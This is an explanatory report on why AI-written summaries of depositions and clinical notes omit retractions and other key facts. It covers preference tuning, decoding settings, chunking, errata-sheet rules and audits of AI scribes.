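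Developers increasingly use language models as raters. These LLM judges have biases, including a preference for longer answers, which could help a summary that includes an extra sentence about the retraction. Tuning could plausibly make a model favour predictable text more when it judges as well as when it writes. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, using short stories and two families of 7-billion-parameter models. The tuned models wrote more predictably than their base models. When they judged which of two stories was better, the estimated increase in their preference for the more predictable one was less than one percentage point, although the data could not rule out an increase of about five points for the most dissimilar pairs.

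### Measured narrowing in Olmo 3

The best stage-by-stage evidence comes from Olmo 3, because its developers released the model as it stood after each stage of training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 of these checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks. They drew 16 outputs for each prompt and measured how much their meanings differed, using numerical representations of sentences. A score of 0 means all 16 have the same meaning.

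Two of the model lines went through the full Olmo 3 post-training sequence, whose middle stage is direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO is designed to reach the same optimum as the reward objective, but it trains the model directly on the pairs of answers. The Think line learned to reason before answering by training on examples written by two other models. The Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model, then trained on examples from a wider range of sources. The table gives their scores on three summarisation datasets.

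| Checkpoint | CNN/DailyMail (news) | XSum (news) | TL;DR (Reddit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.279 | 0.451 | 0.353 |
| Think after fine-tuning | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.168 |
| Think after DPO | 0.059 | 0.064 | 0.159 |
| Think, final | 0.091 | 0.092 | 0.161 |
| Instruct after fine-tuning | 0.223 | 0.282 | 0.268 |
| Instruct after DPO | 0.075 | 0.083 | 0.202 |
| Instruct, final | 0.072 | 0.081 | 0.207 |

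The Think line lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference tuning. The Instruct line recovered much of it with more varied examples, then lost it again under DPO on the two news datasets. Over all 15 tasks, the final models kept 38% (Think) and 34% (Instruct) of the base model's variety. The stage at which variety is lost therefore depends on the training data as well as the method, and a buyer shouldn't assume that preference tuning caused the loss.

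Reinforcement learning narrowed outputs only a little. Models trained with it directly from the base model kept 93% of the base model's variety on average. Theory might suggest a larger loss. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) argues that training for expected reward favours whatever is already common, even among equally good outcomes. The push on each outcome is its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose 54% of summaries omit the retraction, 36% mention it and 10% are garbled, and that the first two kinds earn a reward of 1 and the garbled ones 0. Both acceptable kinds exceed the average of 0.9 by 0.1, but the push is 0.054 for omission and 0.036 for mention, so omission becomes more common relative to mention. The push weakens as the garbled summaries disappear, which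 may be why it has limited effect in practice.

The models with narrower output also wrote better summaries, as judged by GPT-4.1 mini. When it compared their news summaries with the reference summaries, the base model won 26% to 48% of comparisons and the final models won 83% to 95%. Some of the lost variety must therefore have been bad summaries. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements detect a narrower range of outputs but don't identify what was lost. Sixteen nearly identical summaries could all report the retraction or all omit it, and the measurements would not show which.

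### One-sided tuning

Dierking and colleagues examined what happens when training always favours the same kind of answer. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. They covered six cultural dimensions and trained a separate copy of each model towards each end of each dimension. They then tested the models on new questions, both with neutral wording and with an explicit instruction to answer from one side.

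After supervised fine-tuning, Llama-3.1 chose the trained side on all the neutral questions. The share of questions on which it could follow instructions for either side fell from 88% to 0.9%, and its accuracy at recognising which answer belonged to which side fell from 76% to 11%. A short further round of training on recognition alone raised both figures to about 95%, but the model still chose the trained side on 90% of neutral questions.

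With a reward model and a KL penalty, the model chose the trained side on a larger share of neutral questions as β rose, as expected from the formula. The share was 52% at β = 5, 69% at β = 20 and about 90% or more at most values from 50 upwards. At the highest setting, 1,000, the share was almost the same for reward models trained on a 75/25 split of preferences (93%) as for those trained on unanimous preferences (92%), but it was 70% for a 55/45 split.

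Training a summariser on thousands of tidy, one-directional summaries could weaken its response even to an explicit request to report retractions. The experiment makes this plausible but doesn't show it, because its training signal was far more one-sided than a normal mixture of data, and the effect was much smaller when the models answered in their own words. Some checkpoints that always picked the trained option could still argue for the other side in free text.

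### When fine-tuning leaves outputs too varied

Narrowing is not inevitable. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared the variety of a model's outputs with that of the human data it was learning from. They took the chance that two independent model answers to the same prompt match, or the average similarity between them, and divided it by the same quantity for the human answers. A ratio above 1 means the model is too repetitive, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied.

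They fine-tuned four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on answers to three large social surveys and on human solutions to programming problems. Before fine-tuning, three of the models were too repetitive on the surveys, with median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. On the programming problems, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were too varied. More data from the target population moved both high and low ratios towards 1. They also proved that the gap between the model's chance of a repeat and the human one is at most the square root of the excess log loss per answer. The bound is loose for small errors, because an excess of 0.01 nats still permits a gap of 0.1.

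This is consistent with the argument that an ideal model under log loss reproduces its references, because that argument applies to supervised fine-tuning on a representative sample. Preference tuning targets a different distribution, in which the majority is amplified, so more preference data would bring the model closer to that distribution.

A model's summaries can be as varied as the reference summaries and still differ from them in content. If 40% of the references mention a retraction, two references chosen at random agree on whether to mention it with probability 0.4² + 0.6², or 0.52. Two summaries from a model that mentions it 60% of the time agree with the same probability.

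### From opinions and style to facts in a source

Most of this research concerns questions with several acceptable answers, such as opinions, stories and everyday choices. For those, losing variety is a cost in itself. A deposition summary is different because, if the retraction is decisive, every summary should contain it. A model that moves from mentioning it 40% of the time to mentioning it every time has become less varied and more useful. (Whether a summary of many people's views should include minority opinions is a separate question about what belongs in the summary.)

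The mathematics carries over fully because the formula for the optimum is the same for facts and opinions, but the reward is likely to differ. Raters who can check the source have a reason to agree that a retraction matters, and tuning would then amplify their agreement. Stiennon and colleagues improved coverage by using human preferences, which shows that tuning can make summaries more complete. Raters who can't check the source can judge only how fluent and plausible the text is, so the findings on style are a better guide to their preferences.

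The effect sizes measured in these studies don't transfer well to other settings, and none of the studies counted which facts from a source survived each stage of tuning. Post-training is known to make summaries less varied, and slight preferences can become strong tendencies. These effects are a plausible explanation for missing retractions in deposition summaries, and a developer can test it on a particular model.

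### How decoding removes a minority answer

The decoding rule can eliminate a fact even if training has preserved it. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step, which is how a 65% omission rate became 100% in the example of pending test results. Suppose a model has correctly learned to mention the retraction 40% of the time and must choose between starting that clause and ending the sentence. Under greedy decoding it will never mention the retraction, whereas with a learned rate of 60% it would always do so.

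Under greedy decoding, preference tuning therefore matters most when it moves a fact's mention rate across 50%. With β at 10 and a reward gap of 0.2, tuning would reduce a 60% mention rate to 17%, and the greedy output would switch from always reporting the retraction to never reporting it.

Greedy decoding can omit a fact even when including it is more probable overall, because that probability may be split among several wordings. The model might introduce the retraction with "but", "although" or "later", each with a probability of 0.2, or end the sentence with a probability of 0.4. The total probability of mentioning the retraction is 0.6, but greedy decoding chooses the full stop because it is the most probable single token.

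Even a perfect search for the most probable summary would tend to leave out rare facts. Suppose a record contains ten minor facts and the model mentions each one independently 10% of the time. About 65% of its sampled summaries would mention at least one, but the most probable pattern is to mention none. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a study of how to fine-tune and apply pretrained models, describes the mode (the most probable text) as atypical in this way unless the model is nearly certain of what to write.

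Sampling chooses each token at random according to its probability. The temperature, t, controls how random the choice is by raising each probability to the power 1/t and rescaling. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a temperature close to 0 approaches greedy decoding. The 40% mention rate falls to 31% at a temperature of 0.5 and 12% at 0.2.

Nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest leading group whose total reaches a threshold p, and samples only from that group. With p at 0.9, the rule keeps both options when omitting a fact has a probability of 60% and mentioning it has 40%. After tuning has changed the split to 92/8, omission alone passes the threshold, so the model never mentions the fact.

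Karouzos and colleagues combined a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95, which is not an unusual choice. That temperature lowers an 8% mention rate to about 2%. If the software applies the temperature first, as is common, the top-p threshold then removes the mention altogether. In this example, tuning and decoding together reduce a 40% mention rate to 0%, although neither would do so alone with these settings.

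Raising the temperature is a poor remedy. A temperature of 1.5 raises an 8% mention rate only to 17%, and no temperature can make the less likely of two options the more likely one. Higher temperatures also make the text worse, because the same setting applies to every token. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, a preference-tuned model began to produce non-words and fragments of code at a temperature of 1.4.

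### Finding the stage at which a fact was lost

When a summary omits a retraction, five tests can narrow down the cause. They work best on a set of transcripts known to contain retractions, since a single transcript may be unusual.

The first test is to give the model the same transcript and ask whether the witness later changed her identification, and to have it quote the passage. A wrong answer suggests that the model failed to find or understand the retraction. If the answer is right, the model could use the information but didn't select it for the summary. Dierking and colleagues used a similar recognition test to separate models that "can't" from models that "won't". Because a leading question may prompt a false yes, the test also needs transcripts without a retraction. It is worth collecting free-text answers as well as yes-or-no ones, since the models in Dierking's study sometimes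 did much better in free text.

In the second test, the tester writes two summaries that differ only in whether they include the retraction, and has the model score each one after the transcript and the request. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that scoring texts without their prompt made short ones look falsely improbable. The summary with the extra clause will usually have a lower total probability because it is longer, so it is more useful to compare probabilities at the point where the versions diverge. There the tester adds up the probabilities of the various ways to begin the clause and compares the total with the probability of ending the sentence. This test needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

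Sampling works with any model that lets the user set the temperature. The tester generates many summaries at a temperature of 1 with no top-p cutoff, counts how many mention the retraction, and repeats the count with the settings used in deployment. A large drop suggests that decoding is causing the omission. Small samples can mislead. If 8% of summaries mention the retraction, a sample of 20 has a 19% chance of containing no mention, while a sample of 50 has less than a 2% chance. For a model that reasons before answering, counting is more reliable than scoring, because the probability of the final summary depends on the reasoning.

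The fourth test runs the same measurements on the base model and on each later checkpoint. Developers have these, and families such as Olmo 3 publish them. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the tester should present the task as a document to continue, perhaps with a few example summaries. Scoring the same pair of summaries under two checkpoints gives a direct measure of what tuning did:

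change in log odds of the retraction = β × (reward with retraction − reward without)

This follows from the formula for the optimum, and in the worked example it equals 10 × (−0.2), or −2. Real tuning doesn't reach the optimum exactly, but a clearly negative figure over many transcripts shows that tuning made summaries less likely to include the retraction.

Finally, the tester reads the reference summaries for training transcripts that contain retractions and counts how many report them. If only 40% do, the model may omit retractions because it has learned to imitate these summaries well. The tester also checks the preference data, particularly for pairs in which raters preferred a summary that omitted the retraction to one that included it.

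| Pattern in the results | Most likely source of the omission |
|---|---|
| The model answers the direct question wrongly at every checkpoint | It never learned to recognise the retraction, or it loses track of it in a long input |
| The model answers correctly, but many references omit retractions | The reference summaries |
| The references report retractions, but the mention rate falls between two checkpoints | The training stage between those checkpoints |
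| The mention rate is much higher at temperature 1 than with deployment settings | The decoding rule |

Several causes can operate at once, as in the 40% example, so matching one row does not rule out the others. The most reliable way to confirm a cause is to change only the suspected stage and repeat the count. This takes minutes for decoding, but testing the references or the preference data requires correcting a sample and training again.

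## How models handle statements that are later withdrawn

A retraction makes sense only together with the statement it withdraws, so the summariser has to find both passages, recognise that one withdraws the other, and explain this in a sentence or two. By contrast, a summary only needs to include a fact such as a penicillin allergy, because it means the same thing wherever a record mentions it.

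### Why a retraction is hard to summarise

The witness in the deposition example identifies the man twice (pages 42 and 58) and withdraws the identification only once, late in the transcript (page 211). She is also unlikely to announce that she is changing her testimony. She might say "thinking about it now, I couldn't swear to that", which contains neither the man's name nor any word like "identify". Out of context, the remark looks like the hedging common in testimony, most of which a good summary leaves out.

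The wording of a change affects how well models track it. In *Supersede*, Patel (2026) tested whether models can answer questions about a fact that changes during a long conversation, such as where a friend lives. When invented conversations announced each change in a fixed form, leading models that could see the whole conversation answered every question correctly. On 78 questions from LongMemEval, a collection of more natural conversations in which people mention changes in passing, GPT-5.4 answered 92% correctly and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini 82%.

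*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) reports a similar contrast for software that extracts facts from text and marks the old ones as superseded. The software handled about 97% of statements written to a template, but its extraction step handled only about 44% of a messier set of natural-language contradictions. The paper sets the second test aside as flawed, partly because some of its sentences were malformed, so the lower figure is weak evidence.

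The summariser also has to judge how much the speaker has withdrawn. *Honest but Wrong* (2026), a formal treatment of retraction in the ethics of speech, classes a past assertion as maintained, retracted or not retracted. Testimony doesn't always fit these classes neatly. This witness no longer claims to be certain, but she has not said the man was somebody else. "She admitted she was wrong" would overstate the change, and "she expressed some doubt" would understate it if the case depends on her testimony.

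### Four summaries of the same deposition

A summary of this deposition can report the identification, the withdrawal, or both, with or without connecting them.

| Summary | Text | What a lawyer may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | The witness identified the man as the person she saw leaving the building. | The identification is firm, and the case can rest on it. |
| Withdrawal only | The witness could not be sure who left the building. | She never identified anyone, so there is no earlier testimony to use or explain. |
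| Both, unlinked | The witness identified the man she saw leaving the building. She was unsure about a man she had seen. | The doubt concerns a different man, and the identification stands. |
| Both, linked | The witness identified the man as the person she saw leaving the building (pp. 42, 58), but later said she could not be sure it was him (p. 211). | Neither statement misleads, and the lawyer can read all three pages. |

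A system designed to keep only the latest version of each fact would produce the withdrawal-only summary, which looks careful and up to date. That design suits an assistant that needs a user's current address, but in a deposition the earlier answers are still evidence. A lawyer who doesn't know about them won't ask what changed between pages 58 and 211, and may be unprepared when the other side reads page 42 aloud. *StaleBench* (2026), a test of how AI agents' memories handle outdated facts, warns that deleting superseded statements is the wrong mechanism where the history is itself the record, as in audits or contested claims about a person.

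The unlinked summary is harder to catch, because a checker that looks for each fact separately would find both. If the sentence about doubt comes first, the witness also seems to have grown more certain as the questioning went on. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a classification of errors in dialogue summaries, treats a missed turn, turns in the wrong sequence and a link between the wrong items as separate errors. It also has a category for summaries that present what a speaker said as fact. "The man left the building" would be such an error here, and a worse one than the claim-only summary, because it doesn't attribute the claim to the witness.

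Explicitly linking a statement to its withdrawal may also help when the next reader is another model, such as one drafting a case memo from deposition summaries. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) used 317 facts that had later reversed, including 100 in law and 87 in medicine. Outdated documents in the input led models to give wrong answers where they had previously been right. According to *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), which reviews that work, stating explicitly when the old evidence stopped applying helped the larger models. This supports linking only by analogy, because a reversed legal rule differs from a witness's change of mind.

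### When the claim and the withdrawal fall in different chunks

Developers may split a transcript into chunks if it is too long for their model or if they want to save money. Epps, Njoo and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Abstractive Summarization to Court Examinations in a Zero-Shot Setting*, did this with examinations from criminal trials. Their model accepted at most 1,024 tokens, so they summarised each chunk of a longer examination separately and joined the results. If the joined summary exceeded 400 tokens, they summarised it again.

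Suppose the deposition is 250 pages long and the software splits it into five 50-page chunks. The identification appears in the first chunk (page 42) and the second (page 58), and the withdrawal appears in the fifth (page 211). The model that summarises the fifth chunk receives the witness's remark that he or she "couldn't swear to that", but not the earlier testimony that "that" refers to. Its summary may omit the remark or describe it vaguely. Letting neighbouring chunks overlap by a few pages would not help, because 153 pages separate the withdrawal from the nearest identification.

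Repetition also gives the identification an advantage. Suppose, for illustration, that the model keeps each statement 70% of the time, independently in each chunk. The identification appears in two chunks, so at least one chunk summary will contain it 91% of the time (1 − 0.3²). The withdrawal appears in only one, so it survives 70% of the time. The chunk summaries will therefore contain the identification without the withdrawal in 27% of cases, and both in 64%. When both survive, the model that merges the summaries must still recognise that the two statements concern the same man. If it does so four times in five, only 51% of the final summaries will link them. The withdrawal's actual survival rate would probably be lower than 70% because the fifth chunk lacks its context.

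A common alternative is for the model to read one chunk at a time and update a set of running notes, without seeing earlier chunks again. Patel tested this on the same 78 questions, with notes of at most 300 characters. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 92% to 77%, and GPT-4.1 mini's from 82% to 63%. In most of the errors, the notes had either lost the fact or kept its old value. In one case, GPT-5.4 was asked where a friend called Rachel had moved and replied that it had no information about her.

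Three hundred characters is very little space, so Patel also tested GPT-4.1 mini with more. On 25 of the questions, lengthening the conversations from about 2 sessions to about 48 reduced accuracy from 68% to 28%. With 24 times as much space for notes, accuracy was still 28%, as four answers improved and four got worse. Patel concludes that the difficulty is in maintaining the notes, not in understanding the text. With only 25 questions, the test could have missed a moderate benefit from the extra space. The conversations were also about daily life, and a summariser told to watch for changed testimony might keep better notes.

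The simplest remedy is often not to split the transcript. The nine deposition transcripts that Farzi and colleagues used for their checking tool average about 3,760 lines, or 150 pages at the usual 25 lines a page. The leading models can process that much at once. Splitting is still a concern for small models run on an office's own computers, and for summaries that combine several witnesses or several days of testimony.

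### Corrections that arrive after the transcript

In US federal courts, a witness can also change her testimony after her deposition ends, though Abrams and Spencer (2019) warn that many new litigators assume it is final by then. If the witness or a party requests a review before the deposition is complete, Rule 30(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure gives her 30 days to review the transcript or recording after she is notified that it is available. To make "changes in form or substance", she must sign a statement, which lawyers call an errata sheet, that lists the changes and her reasons for them.

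Courts disagree about how much a witness may change her deposition testimony afterward. Ruehlmann (2012), in *A Deposition Is Not a Take Home Examination*, describes some courts that accept any change, even a contradictory one, and others that allow a witness to correct only transcription errors. Where courts accept any change, the original answers stay in the record beside the errata sheet (Federal Bar Association, 2019). Opposing lawyers can still use those answers to challenge the witness, and the judge or jury can weigh both versions. But most federal appeals courts that have considered the question do not let a witness use an errata sheet to contradict the substance of her testimony.

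Some trial courts still allow substantive changes to deposition testimony. In *Hernandez et al v. Rush Enterprises, Inc. et al* (2020), a federal court in Texas considered an errata sheet with many substantive changes, some of which contradicted the deposition. The court denied the relief the defendants wanted, partly because the rule's text does not specify which changes are allowed.

The decisive correction may therefore not be in the transcript. A model that reads all 250 pages perfectly will miss it without the errata sheet, and a summary written before the sheet arrives may be out of date a month later. Silently replacing the old answer with the new one is unsafe under either reading of the rule, because the original answer is still evidence in permissive courts and the new answer may not count in strict ones. A summary that links the two answers works in both cases if it gives the transcript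 page, the errata entry and the witness's stated reason, and leaves the lawyer to judge the legal effect.

### Acknowledging a correction without acting on it

A model may acknowledge a correction and still work from the earlier version, even when the correction is short, recent and clearly visible. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this at Meta in *Clarification Is Not Correction*. In one example, a user asks for help polishing a memo for "tomorrow's review", and the assistant assumes the review is a board meeting. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers who need to know why a product launch failed. The assistant adds the technical causes, but the memo still reads as if it were meant to impress a board.

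They built 290 short dialogues of this kind, covering writing, planning and coding, and added 50 harder or preliminary ones by hand. Each begins with an ambiguous request that a later turn clarifies. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash through 7,160 trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro also served as the judge, deciding whether each answer met the clarified request and scoring its contamination, meaning any traces of the abandoned reading in its wording, content or structure.

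Their theory treats the model's view of the task as a probability that each new turn should update by Bayes' rule. If z is a possible reading of the request, D the dialogue so far and c the clarification, then

p(z | D, c) ∝ p(c | z, D) × p(z | D)

A clarification that contradicts a reading would be very unlikely if that reading were correct, so the reading's probability should fall almost to zero, however likely it seemed before. Contamination suggests that it did not fall that far. A deposition differs from these dialogues because a witness who says "I cannot be sure it was him" may still have seen him. By the same formula, that statement should weaken the identification without eliminating it.

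Both models succeeded less often when the ambiguous request came first than when the clarified request did, even though the information was equivalent by the end. Pro's success rate was 42.8% with the ambiguous request first and 50.0% with the clarified request first, and Flash's was 45.7% and 55.4%. Contamination in the ambiguous-first dialogues was about twice as high for coding (0.256) as for writing (0.125), with planning in between (0.141). Lin and colleagues suggest that an early assumption in code becomes part of the program's structure, whereas a writer can fix one sentence at a time.

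The difference between how often the models acknowledged a correction and how often they acted on it was smaller than the paper's title might suggest. In coding, they acknowledged the correction in 93.5% of cases and revised their work in 86.4%. In planning, the figures were 96.4% and 93.3%. In writing, the task closest to summarising, they revised more often (94.3%) than they acknowledged (84.0%). A fluent acknowledgement is therefore poor evidence of a revision, although the models did revise their work in most cases in all three tasks.

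Lin and colleagues also compared four ways of carrying the dialogue forward: keeping all of it, replacing it with a summary, having the model reason in writing before answering, and maintaining a ledger of the task's single current state.

| Method | Success | Contamination score | Revised after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dialogue history | 43.2% | 0.177 | 90.7% |
| Summary memory | 48.7% | 0.228 | 89.4% |
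| Written reasoning | 44.3% | 0.182 | 87.9% |
| Single-state ledger | 44.6% | 0.295 | 85.8% |

Summary memory gave the best success rate but more contamination than the full history. In a separate analysis, 62.5% of the summaries turned an open question into a settled one, although only 5% recorded the wrong reading. A summary of testimony could do similar damage by turning "I think it was him" into "she identified him" before the model reaches page 211. The ledger had the highest contamination of the four, probably because it had room for only one version of the task. Listing several possible readings was much worse, with a score of 1.029, because that method never removed readings the user had ruled out. A ledger of claims might still work for depositions if each entry records whether the witness later changed it, but this experiment did not test one.

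Telling the model to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild the answer raised success from 17.5% to 27.5% and reduced contamination from 0.100 to zero. Settling the ambiguity before writing the answer also reduced contamination to zero, compared with 1.20 for answering directly. Lin and colleagues describe both as small tests of the mechanism, not general solutions. Still, the tests suggest that when an errata sheet arrives, writing a new summary from the transcript and the sheet together is safer than patching the old one. The instruction to discard earlier assumptions would need care, since it could easily lead to a withdrawal-only summary.

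These results apply only partly to depositions. Lin and colleagues tested two older models from one company, chosen because they would not change during the study, and used one of those models to grade the answers. They acknowledge that a general tendency to favour recent text could explain some of the order effect. In their tasks, the right answer drops the old reading, whereas a deposition summary has to keep the old statement and mark its new status. The study is also closer to the situation of a model that keeps running notes, and so has recorded the identification by page 58, than to that of a model that reads the whole transcript, including page 211, before writing anything.

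### Retracted articles and what a model remembers

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested three open models on 161 articles that had attracted wide attention and that journals had retracted before October 2023. Each model was given an article's title and abstract and asked whether the article had been retracted. GPT OSS 120B wrongly answered no for 82% of the articles, Gemma 3 27B for 84% and DeepSeek R1 70B for 88%. This much-quoted finding is easy to misapply to summaries, because the test did not ask the models to summarize anything.

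Asking a model whether an article was retracted, given only its title and abstract, tests stored knowledge, because these normally don't mention a later retraction. The models had no web access, so they could answer correctly only if they had learned about the retraction in training and could connect it to the article. They had learned a little, since all three correctly recognised the same 14 articles, while independent guessing at their individual rates would have produced an overlap of about 0.5. But even when a model reported a retraction, its explanation was usually wrong.

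The study also includes a very small, unplanned test of whether models notice a retraction label in the text they are given. Thelwall used 34,070 comparison articles to check how often the models would wrongly call a sound article retracted, which happened in only about 0.1% of usable answers on full texts. Three of these articles turned out to have "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and the models, given the full texts, answered correctly in eight of nine cases. Three articles with such a prominent label are little evidence of how models would handle a hedged remark deep in a long document, but the result differs greatly from the main one.

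Training a model to forget retracted claims does not yet work reliably. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tried several methods on claims from 91 retracted papers. With one method, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's exact-match accuracy fell from 88% to 45% on the questions used in training, but only from 85% to 78% on other questions about the same claims. Another method suppressed both sets of answers in a Llama model, but lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 65% to 51%. Anyone summarising research is better off looking up each article's status and putting any retraction notice in the model's input.

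### What studies of court and deposition summaries have measured

Research on testimony has so far measured the general quality of summaries. Epps and colleagues had two people rate summaries of 59 examinations from five trial transcripts. A summary counted as complete only if it omitted no essential detail, so in principle omitting a retraction would have made it fail. But the raters, who were not lawyers, often disagreed about completeness. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.16 to 0.31 across four ways of formatting the transcript. Labelling the speakers "The Examiner" and "The Witness" gave more complete summaries than rewriting the dialogue in the style of a news report. The model was a news summariser that is now dated, and one of its summaries wrongly placed Edward Snowden in a fight.

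Bhardwaj and colleagues assembled a larger collection of 376 witness interrogations about 149 crime-related events, with human summaries of each. Their annotators labelled every exchange as event details, factual details, character description or filler, and agreed well on the labels (a kappa of 0.83). None of the labels marks a change of testimony. Filler includes redundant exchanges, such as one in the published example where a witness repeats an earlier answer. A hurried annotator could mistake a witness changing an answer for one repeating it. The interrogations are short, at about 15 exchanges each, so a claim and its withdrawal could never be far apart.

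The tool that Farzi and colleagues built comes closest to what a lawyer needs to check a summary for omissions. It extracts self-contained facts from a deposition, with page and line references, and marks each as present, partly present or missing in the summary. They demonstrated it on their nine transcripts but did not report how often the summaries omitted facts or how often the tool missed an omission. Because the tool splits testimony into self-contained facts, it may also list the identification and its withdrawal separately. It could then mark both as present in a summary that does not connect them.

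None of these studies measured how often summaries report that a witness retracted testimony, and there appears to be no published test that does. It is therefore unknown how often current models omit a retraction or fail to link it to the original statement. Patel's questions about changed facts are probably the nearest substitute, but each one points the model to the fact that changed.

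## Deciding which facts a summary must not lose

Evaluators can count omissions only if they have a statement of what the summary should contain. For a given use, this can be a short written list of the types of fact every summary must keep, such as retractions for a litigation team or drug allergies for a clinic. The people who will act on the summaries should agree on the list before anyone compares models. Otherwise, whoever wrote the reference summaries or the instructions for an LLM judge decides what matters, often without anyone noticing.

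### What audits of clinical notes find missing

Medicine offers the most evidence on what summaries leave out, because many clinics now use AI scribes, products that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes, because one scribe wrote two notes per consultation. The consultations were 57 recorded UK sessions with actors as patients, 45 US outpatient visits and 40 scenarios that the researchers wrote. A language model searched every note twelve times for errors. That model and one from another company then tried to refute each error it had rated important, and a third model settled disagreements. Of 5,898 candidate errors, 618 survived, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one of these.

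The largest group, with 111 findings, concerned allergies and medication. In one consultation, the patient answered the question about allergies, but the note recorded a prescription and no allergy status. In another, the note halved the paracetamol dose. Another 53, all from one product, were notes that left out the diagnosis the clinician had given the patient. These counts overstate the number of distinct errors because several searches could find the same one. The 111 findings come from about 47 errors.

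Eleven of the findings concern retractions, and all of them come from a single consultation. The clinician proposed a thumb spica, a kind of splint, and immediately corrected this, saying "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Two of the products still recorded the spica as treatment given. Because the findings come from one consultation, they show that the failure happens but not how often. They fitted none of the categories that Fox and colleagues had taken from earlier studies of scribe errors, so an office that copied its list from those categories would have no entry for retractions.

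Three earlier audits found that omissions were the most common kind of error. *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024) examined three notes that ChatGPT-4 wrote for each of 14 acted visits. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tested five scribes on audio of the same 14 visits. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) tested two scribes on 11 scripts adapted from real visits, which a researcher and a medical resident read aloud.

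| Audit | Notes | How reviewers found errors | Errors | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernberg and colleagues | 42 | Checked each note against a list of expected elements | 23.6 per case | 86.3% |
| Anderson and colleagues | 70 | Checked each note against a list of expected elements | 16.4 per case | 76.3% |
| Biro and colleagues, product A | 22 | Residents who had read the script reviewed the note | 66 in total | 83% |
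| Biro and colleagues, product B | 22 | Residents who had read the script reviewed the note | 61 in total | 54% |
| Fox and colleagues | 565 | Models proposed errors and other models tried to refute them | 618 findings | 23.1% |

Anderson and colleagues judged that 13 errors risked severe harm or death, and nine of these involved omissions. For one visit, two of the five scribes left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy.

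Summaries of existing patient charts show a similar pattern. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* draws on 147 sets of written comments from ten physicians who used an AI chart review tool. According to Lin and Welch, the physicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 hallucinations (statements that the record did not support). The physicians commented freely, without a checklist, so they could report only the gaps they noticed. Most of them still found the tool useful. One of the hallucinations could have affected treatment because it changed a patient's "moderate" heart valve disease to "severe".

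### Why the omission rates differ so much

Some of the gap between 23.1% and 86.3% comes from the denominator. A share of errors does not measure how many notes have something missing. If a scribe makes 60 omissions and 40 other errors, omissions are 60% of errors. Halving the other errors would raise that share to 75%, even though the scribe would omit as much as before. Lin and Welch also cite an evaluation of emergency department summaries written by GPT-4 that counted summaries instead of errors. It found omissions in 47% of them and hallucinations in 42%, a much smaller contrast than 46 against 5.

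The number of omissions found also depends on how reviewers search for them. Kernberg's and Anderson's teams used the same lists of expected elements, so their reviewers would record every missing element as an omission, whereas Biro's residents had to remember what the note lacked. The lists were also long. Anderson and colleagues counted 16.4 errors per case and found 26.3% of elements missing or wrong, which implies about 60 elements for a visit averaging 13 minutes. The scribes' notes averaged 444 words, or about seven words per element.

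Fox and colleagues measured the effect of the reviewer's strictness by having one model judge the same 1,295 candidate errors, drawn from 115 of their notes, under two sets of instructions. The model accepted 9.3% of the candidates when told to reject any it could defensibly reject, and 79.0% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of these notes found to contain an error was 27.8% under the full strict procedure and 96.5% under the lenient instructions. The headline figure of 31.3% therefore reflects a strict review, and a buyer can't compare it with a vendor's figure without seeing the vendor's review instructions.

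The strict review accepted 24.6% of the candidates from the search for fabricated content but only 6.1% of those from the search for omissions, because whether a fact should have been in the note is a matter of judgement. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, ten were rejected because the fact appeared somewhere else in the note. An office therefore has to specify in its list whether an allergy mentioned only in the last paragraph counts as recorded.

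The products themselves also differ, since the same reviewers, using one standard, found shares 29 percentage points apart for Biro's two scribes. But when studies count the same unit, their results can be close. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, and they cite a pilot by Taylor and colleagues in which physicians reviewing 356 of their own notes reported accidental omissions in 18%.

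For someone listing the facts a summary must keep, the kinds of fact that audits found missing are more useful than the omission rates. But a fact that is often omitted may not matter much. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, the most frequent omissions were psychosocial context, normal findings and symptoms that patients reported. Omitting a report of chest pain could matter far more than omitting a normal finding, which often changes nothing. General quality ratings don't separate serious omissions from minor ones either. Reviewers in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found omissions from all six scribes they tested and still rated every product's notes good or excellent.

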